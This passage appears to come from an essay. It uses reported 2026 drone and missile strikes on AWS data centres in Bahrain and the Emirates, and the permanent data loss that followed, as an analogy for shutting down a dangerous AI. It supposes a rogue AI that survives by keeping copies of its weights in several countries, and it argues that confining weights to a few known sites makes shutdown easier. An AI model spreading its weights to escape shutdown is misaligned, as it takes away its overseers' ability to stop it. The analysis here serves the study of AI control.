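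The buildings took far longer to recover. AWS first said that restoring power and connections would take at least a day, then stopped giving estimates. It later expected to need several months, according to a notice quoted in *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (Tom's Hardware). Further strikes followed, and the loss of a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline.

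*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS gave up on recovering some of the data. It could not restore anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. AWS was still working on the other two zones and replacing damaged equipment. For Bahrain, it promised only a further update in early 2027. Haranas reports that most customers had already resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

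Destroying the machines therefore permanently erased data that existed nowhere else, but only briefly interrupted many services that had a copy. An AI with its weights stored in several countries would also have copies to recover from. But recovery would probably be harder for a rogue AI that was being hunted than it was for AWS's customers. AWS urged them to move and sold them space on its other servers, whereas the AI would need space from companies that were trying to keep it out.

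Some customers couldn't move because, as Christian points out, the law often requires banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep their data inside the country. They had to wait while the local sites were down. Being tied to those sites was a serious weakness for a hospital, but a similar restriction would make a dangerous AI model easier to shut down. If a developer kept the only copies of the weights at a few known sites and prevented the weights from leaving, switching off those sites would stop the model completely.
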